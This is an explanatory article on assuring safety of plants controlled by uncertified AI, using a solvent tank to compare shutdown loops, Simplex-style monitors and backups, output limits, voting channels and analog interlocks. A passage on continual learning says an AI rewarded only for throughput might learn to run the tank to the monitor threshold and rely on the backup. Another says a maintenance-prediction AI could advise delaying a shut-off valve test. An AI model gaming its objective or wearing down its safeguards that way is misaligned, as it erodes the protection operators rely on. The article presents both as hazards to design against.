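# Using uncertified AI in systems whose safety rests on independent conventional equipment

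## The idea of claiming safety for the system and not for the AI

Engineers can let an artificial intelligence (AI) control a dangerous machine without showing that the AI is safe, provided that other equipment prevents the harm it could do. The AI might run a chemical process that has a shutdown system and a relief valve, or fly an aircraft that a simpler controller can take over. Safety then depends on parts that engineers already know how to assess. The principle is older than AI. Nuclear plants have reactor trip systems separate from their normal controls, and railway signals switch to "stop" when the signalling system detects a fault.

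In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) asks whether a nuclear plant can use AI safely even if the AI itself is not safe. Bye, who works on a nuclear research project at Halden in Norway, gives the example of a tank in the chemical industry. A conventional controller was no use for holding the level in the tank, but a trained machine-learning agent did it perfectly. Before a nuclear plant adopted such an agent, Bye would want it confined to a few inputs and outputs so that engineers could test it for exactly that job. Back-up safety systems would deal with the consequences if it still failed. The safety claim may then rest on the traditional systems that run in parallel with the AI, but how much of the claim, if any, must rest on the AI is still to be settled.

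### The terms, with a boiler as the example

Suppose an AI adjusts the burner of a steam boiler to save fuel, and a spring-loaded relief valve opens by itself when the pressure reaches a set limit. A *safety claim* is a statement that a system will not cause a named harm more often than a stated rate. Here, the claim is that the boiler will explode no more than once in a thousand years. The *safety case* is the structured argument and evidence that the owner offers for such claims about a system in a given use.

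Letting out steam before the pressure gets too high is a *safety function*, an action that prevents or limits a particular harm. The valve is a *protective system*, which is equipment separate from the normal controls that performs safety functions. In a refinery or a reactor, the protective system has its own sensors and logic and can shut the plant down. Each time the pressure reaches the limit, it places a *demand* on the valve, and the chance that the valve then sticks shut is its *probability of failure on demand*. When the burner is off and the pressure is low, the boiler is in a *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain without harming anyone. A train is in a safe state when it is stationary, but an aircraft in flight has no safe state that simple.

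*Credit* is the share of a safety claim that depends on a component behaving well. If the valve fails on one demand in a thousand, and demands come once a year, the boiler will burst about once in a thousand years. But the demand rate depends partly on the AI. With the same valve, a faulty AI that drove the pressure to the limit every day would cut the expected time to an explosion to under three years. A safety case that takes no credit for the AI must therefore hold even under the AI's worst behaviour, including demands far more frequent than anyone planned.

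### Why a neural network resists a safety claim

Conventional safety engineering depends on knowing what a component should do and how it does it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe how engineers identify the hazards, write requirements that remove or reduce them, specify how the system will work, and verify that the finished product meets the specification. They report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification; the faults were in requirements that did not deal with every hazard.

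A neural network breaks this chain at the specification. Developers use machine learning for tasks that they cannot easily reduce to rules, such as recognising a road sign in a video image. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that developers use a representative set of examples instead of a detailed specification. For a camera in the open world, no such set can contain every possible input. Inspecting the network does not fill this gap, because its behaviour emerges from training and is encoded in many numerical parameters. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) judge in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that formal proofs about networks with large numbers of parameters are not yet practical.

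That leaves testing, which needs no knowledge of the internals at all.

### How far testing can go

If a component fails on a fraction *p* of demands, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true fraction is no higher than *p*, a tester needs enough failure-free tests to bring that chance down to 5%, which is about 3/*p* tests. A claim of one failure in 1,000 demands therefore needs about 3,000 demands without a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give 4,600 demands for the same claim at 99% confidence, and 30,000 for a claim of one in 10,000 at 95%. A test rig can often run that many demands for a shutdown system.

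A controller that acts continuously needs a claim expressed per hour, and the same rule soon requires impractically long periods of operation. The hours in the table below come from Ladkin and Littlewood, and the last two columns convert them into calendar time.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | One copy, running day and night | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
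| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

Civil aviation's requirement is stricter than the bottom row of the table. Two analyses from 1993 remain the standard references on what that implies. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that the average wait to see a single failure in testing would be over a million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same limit on testing by a different method. If an observer knows only that a program has run for *t*₀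 hours without failing, the chance that it runs a further *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000, and an even chance of a further billion requires a billion failure-free hours first.

Even the modest rows apply only under strict conditions. The tester must detect every failure, and the inputs in later use must follow the same distribution as the inputs in the test. Ladkin and Littlewood require the distributions to be "identical", not just "similar". They give the example of software that stops doing its critical job when one particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. A long and clean operating record would not contain that combination, so it would give no warning to a new user whose plant produced it. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did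 not depend on satellite positioning signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer. The condition on inputs is harder to meet with neural networks because, as Paterson and colleagues note, even small changes in the inputs may affect how well a model performs. An AI that keeps learning in service poses a greater difficulty, because the controller has changed since it was tested.

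Aircraft software still gets certified because engineers combine what they know of the design with what they see in tests. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) shows how much that knowledge adds. Suppose an assessor has examined how a system works and is 95% confident that it contains no faults. After *n* hours of testing without failure, that assessor can expect about another 10*n* hours without failure, while someone who knew only the test results could give just even odds on another *n*. If the few aircraft in service in the first year will fly 100,000 hours in total, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing is enough to start, and each year without failure then supports the next year's flying. The same calculation would apply to a neural network if anyone could justify the 95% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can at present,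 because nobody understands neural networks well enough.

Butler and Finelli found an exception to their own result. A system takes far less time to test if it receives inputs rarely and testers can run each one quickly. At ten inputs a second, their aviation requirement takes over a million years to test. At one input a day, with each test lasting a tenth of a second, it takes about sixteen months. They warn that systems with infrequent inputs usually need longer to test on each one, so the gain is smaller in practice. Still, a protective system that must act once a year is closer to this exception than a controller that acts ten times a second, and it may only have to meet a target of one failure in 1,000 demands. The protective system is also simple enough to understand. Claiming safety for it instead of for the AI therefore makes the evidence practical to gather.

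### Safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen, who work at the same Norwegian institute as Bye, call this strategy "safe use of AI" and contrast it with "safe AI". They observe that AI is software, so an AI with a safety function needs as much assurance as any other safety-critical software. Testing the AI from outside cannot provide that assurance. The developer must therefore choose a kind of AI simple enough to assure, restrict what the model may learn, or reject every output that breaks a fixed rule. Each option makes the AI less capable. For example, a rule that rejects unacceptable outputs will sometimes reject one that was cleverer than anything a conventional controller would have produced.

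Winther and Fredriksen then ask what the AI is for. People usually buy a machine to do a job such as moving goods or making chemicals, rather than for its safety, and AI may do that job better. If conventional equipment performs the safety functions, odd behaviour by the AI will trip the protective system and stop the plant. Winther and Fredriksen count that as a reliability problem, which costs money but needs much less rigorous assurance than a safety problem. The boiler example shows the limit of this reasoning, since a protective system that trips often enough will eventually fail to trip. Within that limit, developers have a lot of freedom. The AI can even continue to learn while it runs, because the safety argument doesn't depend on its internal workings. Winther and Fredriksen sketch two ways of adding such an AI to an existing plant and prefer the one with a separate safety function.

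Their illustration from road vehicles is less convincing than the principle. They would let AI handle cruise control, while radar or laser sensors with simple rules would prevent collisions and a cable buried in the road would keep the car in its lane. Few roads have such a cable, and they name autonomous driving as a case where AI may be the only realistic option. Process plant suits the argument better. Bloomfield and Rushby point out in their work on where AI assurance might go wrong that a protective system can judge the state of a reactor core from a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity. It needs no detailed model of the core and no model of the AI.

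Bloomfield and Rushby have named the two outlooks in terms that can be used across industries. In the *dependability perspective*, designers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler, well-understood systems that guard against its failures. In the *trustworthiness perspective*, they try to justify confidence in the AI itself through careful training, internal restrictions and examination of the model. Bloomfield and Rushby treat these as the ends of a spectrum and place a design on it by how much credit the AI is given, from none at the dependability end to full credit at the trustworthiness end. The dependability end has a precedent in how engineers learned to use bought-in software of uncertain origin inside critical systems.

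In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby urge developers to engineer systems that use AI safely instead of trying to make AI safe by adjusting models. They welcome improvements to the models and consider them necessary but not sufficient. They think those who focus on the models overlook how rare failures must be before a critical system can be called safe, and that the harm depends on the surroundings in which the AI works. For that reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

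### Safe AI

The case for assuring the learned component begins with jobs that conventional equipment does badly. Paterson and colleagues, at the University of York, list perception in road vehicles and hazard identification in shipping among them, and note that failures of machine learning have already caused deaths. If only the learned component can detect the hazard, a safety case that leaves that component out is missing a central part. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, also from York, write in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes still hold but need additional methods where software has learned to perceive and decide.

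The York group's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), has six stages, which cover assurance scope, safety requirements, data, training, model verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of a written safety case. Paterson and colleagues work through the example of a car that must obey stop signs. They start from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver, and derive requirements for the object-detection component. It must detect a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a sign that is not there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They translate these requirements into a minimum score that the model must achieve even in rain, fog and glare and for signs that are damaged or half hidden. They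 also set requirements for the relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness of the training data.

A 95% detection rate is low compared with the figures from aviation, and it can be enough only because the camera delivers many frames of each sign and the rest of the car combines them. Combining frames helps as long as their errors do not all have the same cause. A branch in front of the sign, for example, could spoil every frame on the approach. The method does not change the arithmetic of testing, but it can give an assessor reasons for confidence before the tests begin, and in Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation that earlier confidence strengthens the result. The two camps disagree about how far evidence about data and training can justify confidence in a system whose workings nobody can follow.

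AMLAS was developed around models that developers train once on labelled examples and then freeze. A plant controller may learn by trial and error, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to that kind of learning. Aviation has a similar approach called learning assurance, which relies on evidence about the data and the training process, whereas older rules relied on evidence about hand-written code. The survey *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) lists an early concept paper in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency gave its first usable guidance for machine learning that assists a human.

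In practice the positions overlap considerably. The original AMLAS guidance, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), tells users to take account of redundancy before they set requirements for the learned component, since non-learned components may reduce the safety requirements it has to meet. If those components meet all the safety requirements, AMLAS has nothing left to assure. On the other side, Winther and Fredriksen say that safe use of AI includes safe AI, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will themselves need AI. Most designs therefore rely on the AI for some of their safety. The practical disagreement is about where to begin. Winther and Fredriksen advise first seeing how far the architecture can reduce the need to trust the AI, then assuring the AI for whatever is left, which seems sound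 for any plant that has a workable protective system.

### Bye's condition

Bye accepts the reasoning about parallel systems but concludes, more cautiously, that nobody should use AI on safety systems or in the control loop without human oversight and control. The control loop means everything that directly affects the state of the plant in real time, including the operators. One reason for caution is that AI engineers may be pleased with correct answers 94% of the time, whereas nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. The other is that designers cannot foresee everything. Some of their assumptions will prove false, a supposedly confined AI may have hidden links to other systems, and the AI and its safeguards may share a cause of failure that nobody has thought of.

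Bye relies on human operators to handle unforeseen events, but has doubts about them too. People who only watch for long periods may lose the skill to step in, and it is unclear what oversight means if they don't understand what the AI is doing. Hawkins and colleagues raise the related worry of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Winther and Fredriksen's paper does not cover the interaction between people and AI. Bye's requirement for an operator is based on expert judgement, not trials. A safety case that relies on an operator must also support a claim about the operator, whose failure rate is hard to estimate. Bye would consider doing without the operator where the worst possible accident is mild enough, as it might be for a nuclear battery in a satellite or a remote plant deep underground.

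## How the AI, the monitor and the backup are arranged

Whether conventional equipment can support a safety claim depends on how engineers connect it to the AI. A tank like the one in Bye's example is simple enough to illustrate six ways to connect them.

Suppose the tank holds a flammable solvent, and the harm to prevent is an overflow, which happens at 300 cm. The AI reads a level sensor and adjusts the inlet valve to hold the level near 200 cm. A fully open valve raises the level by 10 cm a minute, and a pump at the bottom of the tank lowers it by 5 cm a minute. Before the AI was installed, a simple controller managed the level less smoothly, closing the valve at 210 cm and opening it at 190 cm.

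### A separate shutdown loop

The most robust arrangement gives the tank a second loop that shares nothing with the first. In normal control, a level sensor sends its signal to the AI, which controls the inlet valve. In the shutdown loop, another sensor signals a small logic unit when the level reaches 280 cm, and the unit closes a shut-off valve further up the inlet pipe. Because the two valves are in series on the same pipe, closing either one stops the flow, so a closed shut-off valve keeps liquid out of the tank whatever the AI commands.

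The owner must then prove that the high-level sensor responds at 280 cm, that the logic unit then orders the shut-off valve to close, and that the valve closes against full flow within two minutes, the time the last 20 cm would take to fill with the inlet wide open and the pump stopped. The owner must also prove that the inlet pipe is the only way to fill the tank, since a washing hose or a return line from another vessel would bypass the valve, and that nothing the AI does can disable the loop. The only other thing that matters about the AI's behaviour is how many times a year it drives the level to 280 cm, because the accident rate grows with the number of demands on the loop.

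Reactor trip systems have this form. The principle that an equipment failure should itself lead to the safe state comes from railway signalling. In the shut-off valve, electric current holds the valve open against a spring, so the spring closes it if a cable is cut or a logic unit goes dead.

### A monitor that acts before the shutdown

An emergency shutdown is safe but disruptive, and an AI that often caused one would be of little use. Winther and Fredriksen deal with this in the first of their two scenarios by keeping the old controller. They add an AI and a monitor to a plant that already has an assured protective system and a control system that works fairly well. In every control cycle, the monitor reads the state of the plant and selects either the AI or the old controller to command the actuators in the next cycle. In the tank example, the monitor could switch control of the inlet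 valve to the old controller when the level reaches 250 cm. The old controller would close the valve because the level is above 210 cm, and the pump would lower the level before it reached 280 cm.

This monitor measures conditions in the tank and does not check the AI's commands. That works when the process changes slowly enough for the monitor to detect the effect of a bad command before it does harm. Winther and Fredriksen point out that this arrangement also leaves the AI the most freedom, because the monitor intervenes at the last possible moment.

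Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, describes two other kinds of monitor. *Environment monitors* check that the AI's inputs lie within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. *Health monitors* look for signs of uncertainty inside the AI. A health monitor nearly always depends on the AI's own outputs, so it is about as hard to assure as the AI. Adelard warns against treating an AI's confidence score as a probability, and against relying heavily on detectors of unfamiliar inputs. For the tank, it is better to monitor the level, because a cheap sensor can measure it and the tank cannot overflow without the level rising.

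However, the monitor must not get its information about the plant from the AI. If a neural network estimated the level from a camera image and the monitor used that estimate, one misread image would give both the wrong level. Bloomfield and Rushby do not count such a system as assured, even if engineers have verified the monitor's rule, because a correct rule applied to a wrong level can give a wrong answer.

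Winther and Fredriksen add only one safety claim to those for the shutdown loop, which is that the AI and the monitor do not affect the protective system. They see no reason for this to be a serious problem, since the owner has already shown the same for the old controller. They regard the monitor and the old controller as there to keep the plant running. That is correct if the shutdown loop could handle all the demands that would arrive after the monitor failed. But a safety case that assumes one demand a year because the monitor catches the rest relies on the monitor, which then needs evidence of its own.

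Bloomfield and Rushby describe similar layers in nuclear plants, where an operational control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it inside a safe envelope without stopping it, and the safety claim rests on a shutdown system. They stress that engineers must design the layers together. An AI trained without the monitor might keep the level at 249 cm for good economic reasons, and would then lose control of the valve whenever the surface rippled.

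### A monitor and backup with no shutdown loop

In Winther and Fredriksen's other scenario, the plant has no protective system, and the old controller has always kept the tank safe by itself. Sensor signals go to the monitor, the AI and the old controller, and the monitor chooses which of the two controllers moves the valve. Nothing stands behind that valve. The monitor and the old controller now carry the whole safety claim, and Winther and Fredriksen break it into three claims that Winther first set out in 2006:

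- **Timely detection:** the monitor detects that the plant has left defined bounds and transfers control before the plant becomes unsafe.
- **Adequate recovery:** the old controller can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
- **Non-interference:** neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old controller to fail in that task.

On the tank, timely detection depends on the level sensor as well as the monitor. If the only sensor sticks at 200 cm, the AI, the monitor and the old controller all receive the same false reading, and the tank can overflow without any transfer of control. Adequate recovery also depends on the inlet valve, which both controllers use. If it jams open, neither the AI nor the old controller can shut off the inflow.

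The recovery claim can be harder to prove than the old controller's good record suggests, because the controller has a new job. It used to run all the time, so it rarely had to handle a level far from 200 cm. As a backup, it takes over only when something has already gone wrong, perhaps with the inlet wide open. In *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues give an example with two connected tanks that can hold 0.8 m of water. Their backup controller stops the inflow when the left tank rises above 0.7 m and restarts it when the right tank falls below 0.35 m. It must prevent an overflow, and if the right tank drops below 0.12 m, it must refill that tank to 0.3 m within 30 units of time. The researchers computed the levels the system could reach under the backup controller from a range of starting levels, and checked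 that it never broke either rule. The states from which the backup controller can guarantee safety form its *recoverable region*, and the switching logic must keep the system inside that region while the AI is in control. Maderbacher and colleagues observe that much earlier work assumed a verified backup and correct switching logic, which leaves out the hardest part of the safety case.

Winther and Fredriksen prefer a plant with a separate protective system, but think the monitor and old controller will often be enough without one. They say this depends mainly on how fast the process can change. At its fastest, the solvent rises from 250 cm to 300 cm in five minutes, which is ample time for a computer to change controllers and for a valve to close. A faster process may not leave enough time.

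Adelard's more basic objection is that if a conventional system could do the AI's job, the owner would probably use it in the first place, so a conventional backup is unlikely to exist and control will usually pass to a person. The objection is weaker for upgrades, where the old controller did the job for years, though less well, and for plants with a safe state that is easy to reach. In Bye's tank, for example, a very simple controller could close the inlet, even though no conventional controller could hold the level. The objection is strongest where the backup has to keep doing something difficult, as in an aircraft or a car.

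The designer also has to decide when the AI gets control back. If the monitor used 250 cm in both directions, the two controllers could swap places every few seconds as the level hovered there. A lower threshold for the return, say 220 cm, prevents that. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues) treats the return as a separate step with its own proof, in which the backup may hand over only when the monitor's original condition holds again. The owner may also want to limit the number of returns. If the old controller has to take over three times in a day, the AI is probably faulty, and leaving the old controller in charge only reduces efficiency somewhat.

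### From software upgrades to an aviation standard

An unverified controller with a verified backup and verified switching logic is called a *Simplex architecture*. It began as a way to upgrade feedback-control and radar systems safely while they were running, and its developers saw a similar need in factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a better process demonstrated in a pilot plant. The last change to the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars, and the line manager did not want to risk another. Simplex let engineers load new software with a trusted "safety unit" ready to take over.

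The developers demonstrated the design with an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless the controller keeps moving its base. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. The developers report that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it. This demonstration is only modest evidence that the design would work in a chemical plant. The design is relevant to neural networks because it doesn't depend on predicting how the new software might fail.

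*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) generalised the idea. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains Simplex with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program reorder a list but prevent it from adding, changing or deleting items. A verified checker then checks whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore always correct, whatever does the fast sorting.

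In control, unlike in sorting, nobody may be able to say whether a command, such as opening an inlet valve to 63%, is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the backup could still stabilise the plant after the command. If it might not be able to, the system rejects the command; otherwise it accepts it. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been used for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

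Winther's 2006 proposal applied similar reasoning to AI. Winther and Fredriksen use the term *safety bag* for any architecture that prevents an AI failure from putting the plant in a hazardous state. Aviation engineers call the idea *runtime assurance*, a term the US Air Force Research Laboratory first applied to it in 2013, according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*. ASTM International turned the idea into a standard for drones, F3269, in 2017. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), divides a system into the components below.

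| Component in F3269 | What it does | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the main job, without assurance | The AI |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on only data that the assured components can use | Compares the level reading with the measured flow in and out |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects the source of commands | Compares the level with 250 cm |
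| Switch | Passes on the commands of the selected source | Connects the AI or the old controller to the valve |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system in a safe state | The old controller |

All of these components except the complex function need assurance. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the second edition, the designer first determines the level of assurance that the AI's job would require, and the simpler components that guard the AI must then meet that level. A person can also serve as the complex function or as a recovery function.

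ASTM separates the limit that the system must never cross, 300 cm on the tank, from the threshold at which the monitor acts, 250 cm. Crossing the limit counts as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system, whatever the AI did. The standard uses *coverage* to mean the range of operation in which both a monitor and a recovery function are available. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend checking for both in every condition in which the AI is meant to work. Where either is missing, the designer must supply it or forbid the AI to operate there. For example, if staff remove the level sensor for cleaning, the tank has no working monitor, and the AI should not run until they put the sensor back.

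Examples from Nagarajan and colleagues show how flexible the pattern is. In one, a machine-learning autopilot continues to learn in flight. If the autopilot commands an unsafe manoeuvre, a recovery function takes over, and the pilot can also disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. In another, from the German Aerospace Center, a cargo drone's monitor checks only the drone's position. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight to keep it from flying over a populated area. This recovery function sacrifices the aircraft, which is acceptable only because nobody is on board and the land below is empty.

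### Limits on the AI's output

Some designs have no switch and instead limit the AI's output so that every possible command is safe. Adelard gives two examples, software that caps an output at a maximum value and a physical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far. The signal runs from the AI through the limit to the valve, and the system keeps operating normally whatever the AI commands. The owner has to prove that the limit holds and that the plant stays safe under every sequence of commands within it.

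The tank shows why the word "sequence" matters. If a software clamp limits the inlet valve to 60% of its full flow, the level rises by at most 1 cm a minute while the pump runs, but an AI that kept the valve at 60% would still overflow the tank in 100 minutes. A 50% limit balances the pump exactly, so the level cannot rise while the pump runs, but if the pump stops, the tank could overflow in 20 minutes. With either limit, the safety claim depends on something besides the clamp. It would depend on much less if the solvent came from a feed vessel that held less than the free space in the tank, because then no sequence of commands could cause an overflow.

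A software clamp must run outside the AI's program, in code that the AI cannot alter. A mechanical stop on the valve contains no code, but a technician can remove it or set it wrongly. Either kind of limit reduces what the AI can do, and Adelard expects the approach to work only for simple outputs or physically confined machines. Adelard adds that safe limits do not by themselves justify using an AI, since a random number generator behind the same limits would be equally safe. British law requires owners to reduce risk until the effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a test known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Adelard says that to meet this test, the owner must also show that the AI is preferable to conventional equipment.

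### Parallel channels

Engineers can run other controllers beside the AI and combine their commands, instead of monitoring the AI. Railway engineers have long experience with channels of different design. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes an Austrian electronic interlocking, which stops signals and points from being set in conflicting ways. It uses two such channels to meet the safety requirements, and triplicated equipment to keep it available.

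On the tank, the AI and two different conventional controllers could each propose a valve opening, and a voter could send the middle value to the valve. Whatever the AI proposes, the middle value lies between the two conventional proposals or equals one of them. The owner must prove that every opening in that range is safe and that the voter works. The proof fails if both conventional controllers have the same fault. The AI also has little influence, because it can only choose a point between two commands that the plant could have had without it. Sha and colleagues call the general difficulty the "upgrade paradox", in which upgrading a minority of the channels changes nothing and upgrading a majority lets a bug through.

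Voting on the behaviour of the plant instead of on the commands avoids the paradox. One of three computers leads and controls the plant, while the other two check that the plant stays within agreed rules. If the majority finds a violation, they remove the leader from control within twice the longest sampling period after the violation becomes detectable. The leader can therefore issue commands that neither of the others would have chosen, as long as the plant stays within the rules. The voting computers are in effect monitors, so they need the same proofs of timely detection and adequate recovery.

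A simpler rule is to use the safer of two commands. The AI and the old controller each calculate an opening, and a selector passes on the smaller one. The opening therefore never exceeds the old controller's command, and the owner needs to prove only that this command would never overfill the tank and that the selector picks correctly. The rule requires one direction that is always safe. It would not suit the two water tanks of Maderbacher and colleagues, where too little inflow also breaks a requirement, or an aircraft near the ground, where neither climbing nor descending is always safe.

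The claims become much harder to support if the other channels are also neural networks. Some situations are hard for any network to interpret, and no feasible amount of testing can show that two networks fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore call it simplistic to argue that two channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together once in 100 million. They accept that diversity usually makes a system more reliable, and they would use it to reduce the demands on a conventional backup, but not to replace the backup.

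### Hardwired and analog backups

A shutdown loop often runs on its own computer and software, but an analog backup uses neither. On the tank, a float at 285 cm could open an electrical switch, which cuts the current to a relay and lets a spring close the shut-off valve. The owner must prove that the float moves freely, that the switch contacts open and that the spring can close the valve against full flow, but does not have to prove anything about software.

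Such a circuit avoids faults that two computers might share, such as an error in a common operating system or the same mistake by two programming teams. It also avoids most remote attacks, because it has no network address and no program to alter. An attacker who took over the AI could still drive the level to 285 cm repeatedly, but could not stop the float from responding. This protection holds only if the circuit really is analog. Some modern sensors contain a small processor with settings that staff can change over a network, and using one would bring back the software the designer meant to exclude.

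An analog circuit can still fail along with the AI if they share a sensor or a power supply. If the relay took its signal from the AI's level sensor instead of a float, a stuck sensor would stop both from working. A circuit that needs current to close the valve fails in a power cut, so the example uses current to hold the valve open. Maintenance is harder to separate, because a technician who forgets to reconnect one device may forget another. Analog parts can also stick or corrode without anyone noticing, so somebody has to test the float regularly.

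Dedicated digital hardware is an option for the backup between the relay and the ordinary computer. Sha describes plans to generate the backup controller directly as a circuit on a programmable chip, which would make it immune to operating system faults. The circuit could still contain design errors, so the backup would still need to be verified.

### Which arrangements allow the AI to keep learning

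An AI may keep learning in service if no claim in the safety case depends on what it has learned. Winther and Fredriksen allow such learning. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict how a learning AI will change, and in most cases infeasible to show that every possible change is safe. But it makes an exception for uses in which the system can tolerate any future behaviour by the AI, and Winther and Fredriksen are trying to build such a system.

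The shutdown loop, whether digital or analog, meets this condition if it can handle the demands that the worst possible AI would place on it. If the safety case assumes fewer demands, something other than the AI has to enforce that assumption, such as a counter that disconnects the AI after a set number of shutdowns. Hard limits meet the condition when every sequence of permitted commands is safe. The "safest command wins" rule also meets it, because the old controller's ceiling still applies.

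The monitor with a backup controller needs more care. In one example, Slagel and colleagues leave the dynamics of an aircraft's untrusted controller unspecified but assume an upper limit on the aircraft's speed. That limit stays valid as the AI learns if it comes from the engine and the airframe, but further learning could make it wrong if engineers had set it by watching how the AI usually flies. The tank's 250 cm threshold should therefore allow for a fully open inlet and a stopped pump, even if the AI has never opened the valve beyond 40%. Learning can also change how often the backup is needed. An AI rewarded only for throughput might learn to run the tank up to the threshold and rely on the backup to take over. The tank would be safe each time, but the backup would be working far more often than its designers expected.

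Learning is not acceptable where part of the safety claim rests on the AI. Nagarajan and colleagues report a proposal to give the complex function partial credit for assurance work its developers have already done. That credit applies only to the version they examined. As Adelard notes, a change to the training data can alter a network's behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the change, so the owner would have to repeat the tests. Learning can also undermine credit given to channels for being different from one another, because two networks that learn from the same tank may come to make the same mistakes.

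For these cases, learning in steps is a reasonable compromise. The AI in control stays fixed while a copy learns elsewhere, and the owner assesses the copy before it takes over. The upgrade procedure of Sha and colleagues suits this well. The new software first receives live data and computes commands without sending them. It gets control only when its output has settled, and if the change fails, the system can return to the old version.

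### A checklist for non-interference

All these arrangements rely on the AI being unable to damage the equipment that guards against it. On the technical side, Sha gives three properties to verify. The unverified software must be unable to corrupt the simple component or the software that connects the two, the simple component must run on time, and it must work correctly despite all the faults the designers have allowed for.

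The early Simplex design shows what is needed to separate the AI from its backup when they share a computer. Sha and colleagues gave each subsystem its own region of memory. They either measured the software's use of the processor or gave the safety unit a higher priority, so that faulty software could not use up the processor's time. Where a subsystem had a safety unit, all communication with other subsystems went through that unit. The link to the sensors and actuators could also go through it, so that new software could not bypass it. Bloomfield and Rushby rank such separation among the hardest engineering problems in computer science, and advise using only well-proven products for it. For a tank, adding a second computer probably costs less than making the case that one is enough.

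Separate computers may still depend on the same supplies, such as electrical power. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes an aircraft with triple redundancy in its computers, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. Staff are a less obvious link. Adelard points out that an AI with no connection to a safety function can still affect it through the information it gives them. If the AI that runs the tank also predicts when equipment needs maintenance, it could advise the owner to postpone the next test of the shut-off valve. The checklist below therefore ends with the maintenance staff.

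| What they might share | How the AI or a common fault could defeat the backup | What the owner should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One sensor sticks at 200 cm and misleads both | The backup has its own sensor, preferably of another type, with its own connection to the tank |
| Actuators | The AI's constant adjustments wear out the only valve | The backup has its own valve, and closing it stops all flow into the tank |
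| Power | A fault in the AI's computer cuts the supply to both | The backup has its own supply, or loss of power closes its valve |
| Network | The AI floods the network and delays the backup's command | The backup's signals travel on their own wires |
| Computing hardware | The shared processor overheats or crashes | The backup runs on separate hardware, or a well-proven system keeps the programs apart |
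| Timing | A long calculation by the AI makes the monitor miss its turn | The monitor runs first in every cycle, and a late command from the AI transfers control to the backup |
| Write access | The AI or a software update changes the shutdown level from 280 cm to 320 cm | The AI can read the backup's settings at most, and changing them requires a person at the equipment |
| Maintenance staff | One technician makes the same calibration error on both sensors, or the AI's advice delays a test | Different people work on the two systems, or the same people on different days, and the test dates do not depend on the AI |

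## Proofs that a monitor can step in early enough

A monitor is useful only if it transfers control while the backup can still prevent the harm, a requirement that Winther and Fredriksen call timely detection. Because nobody can predict what an AI will do next, control engineers base the proof on the physical limits of the plant. For example, a pipe can deliver only so much liquid in a second, whatever command its valve receives. If the backup could still prevent the harm after the worst that the plant can do between two checks, the guarantee holds for any AI.

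### Recoverable states and invariant sets

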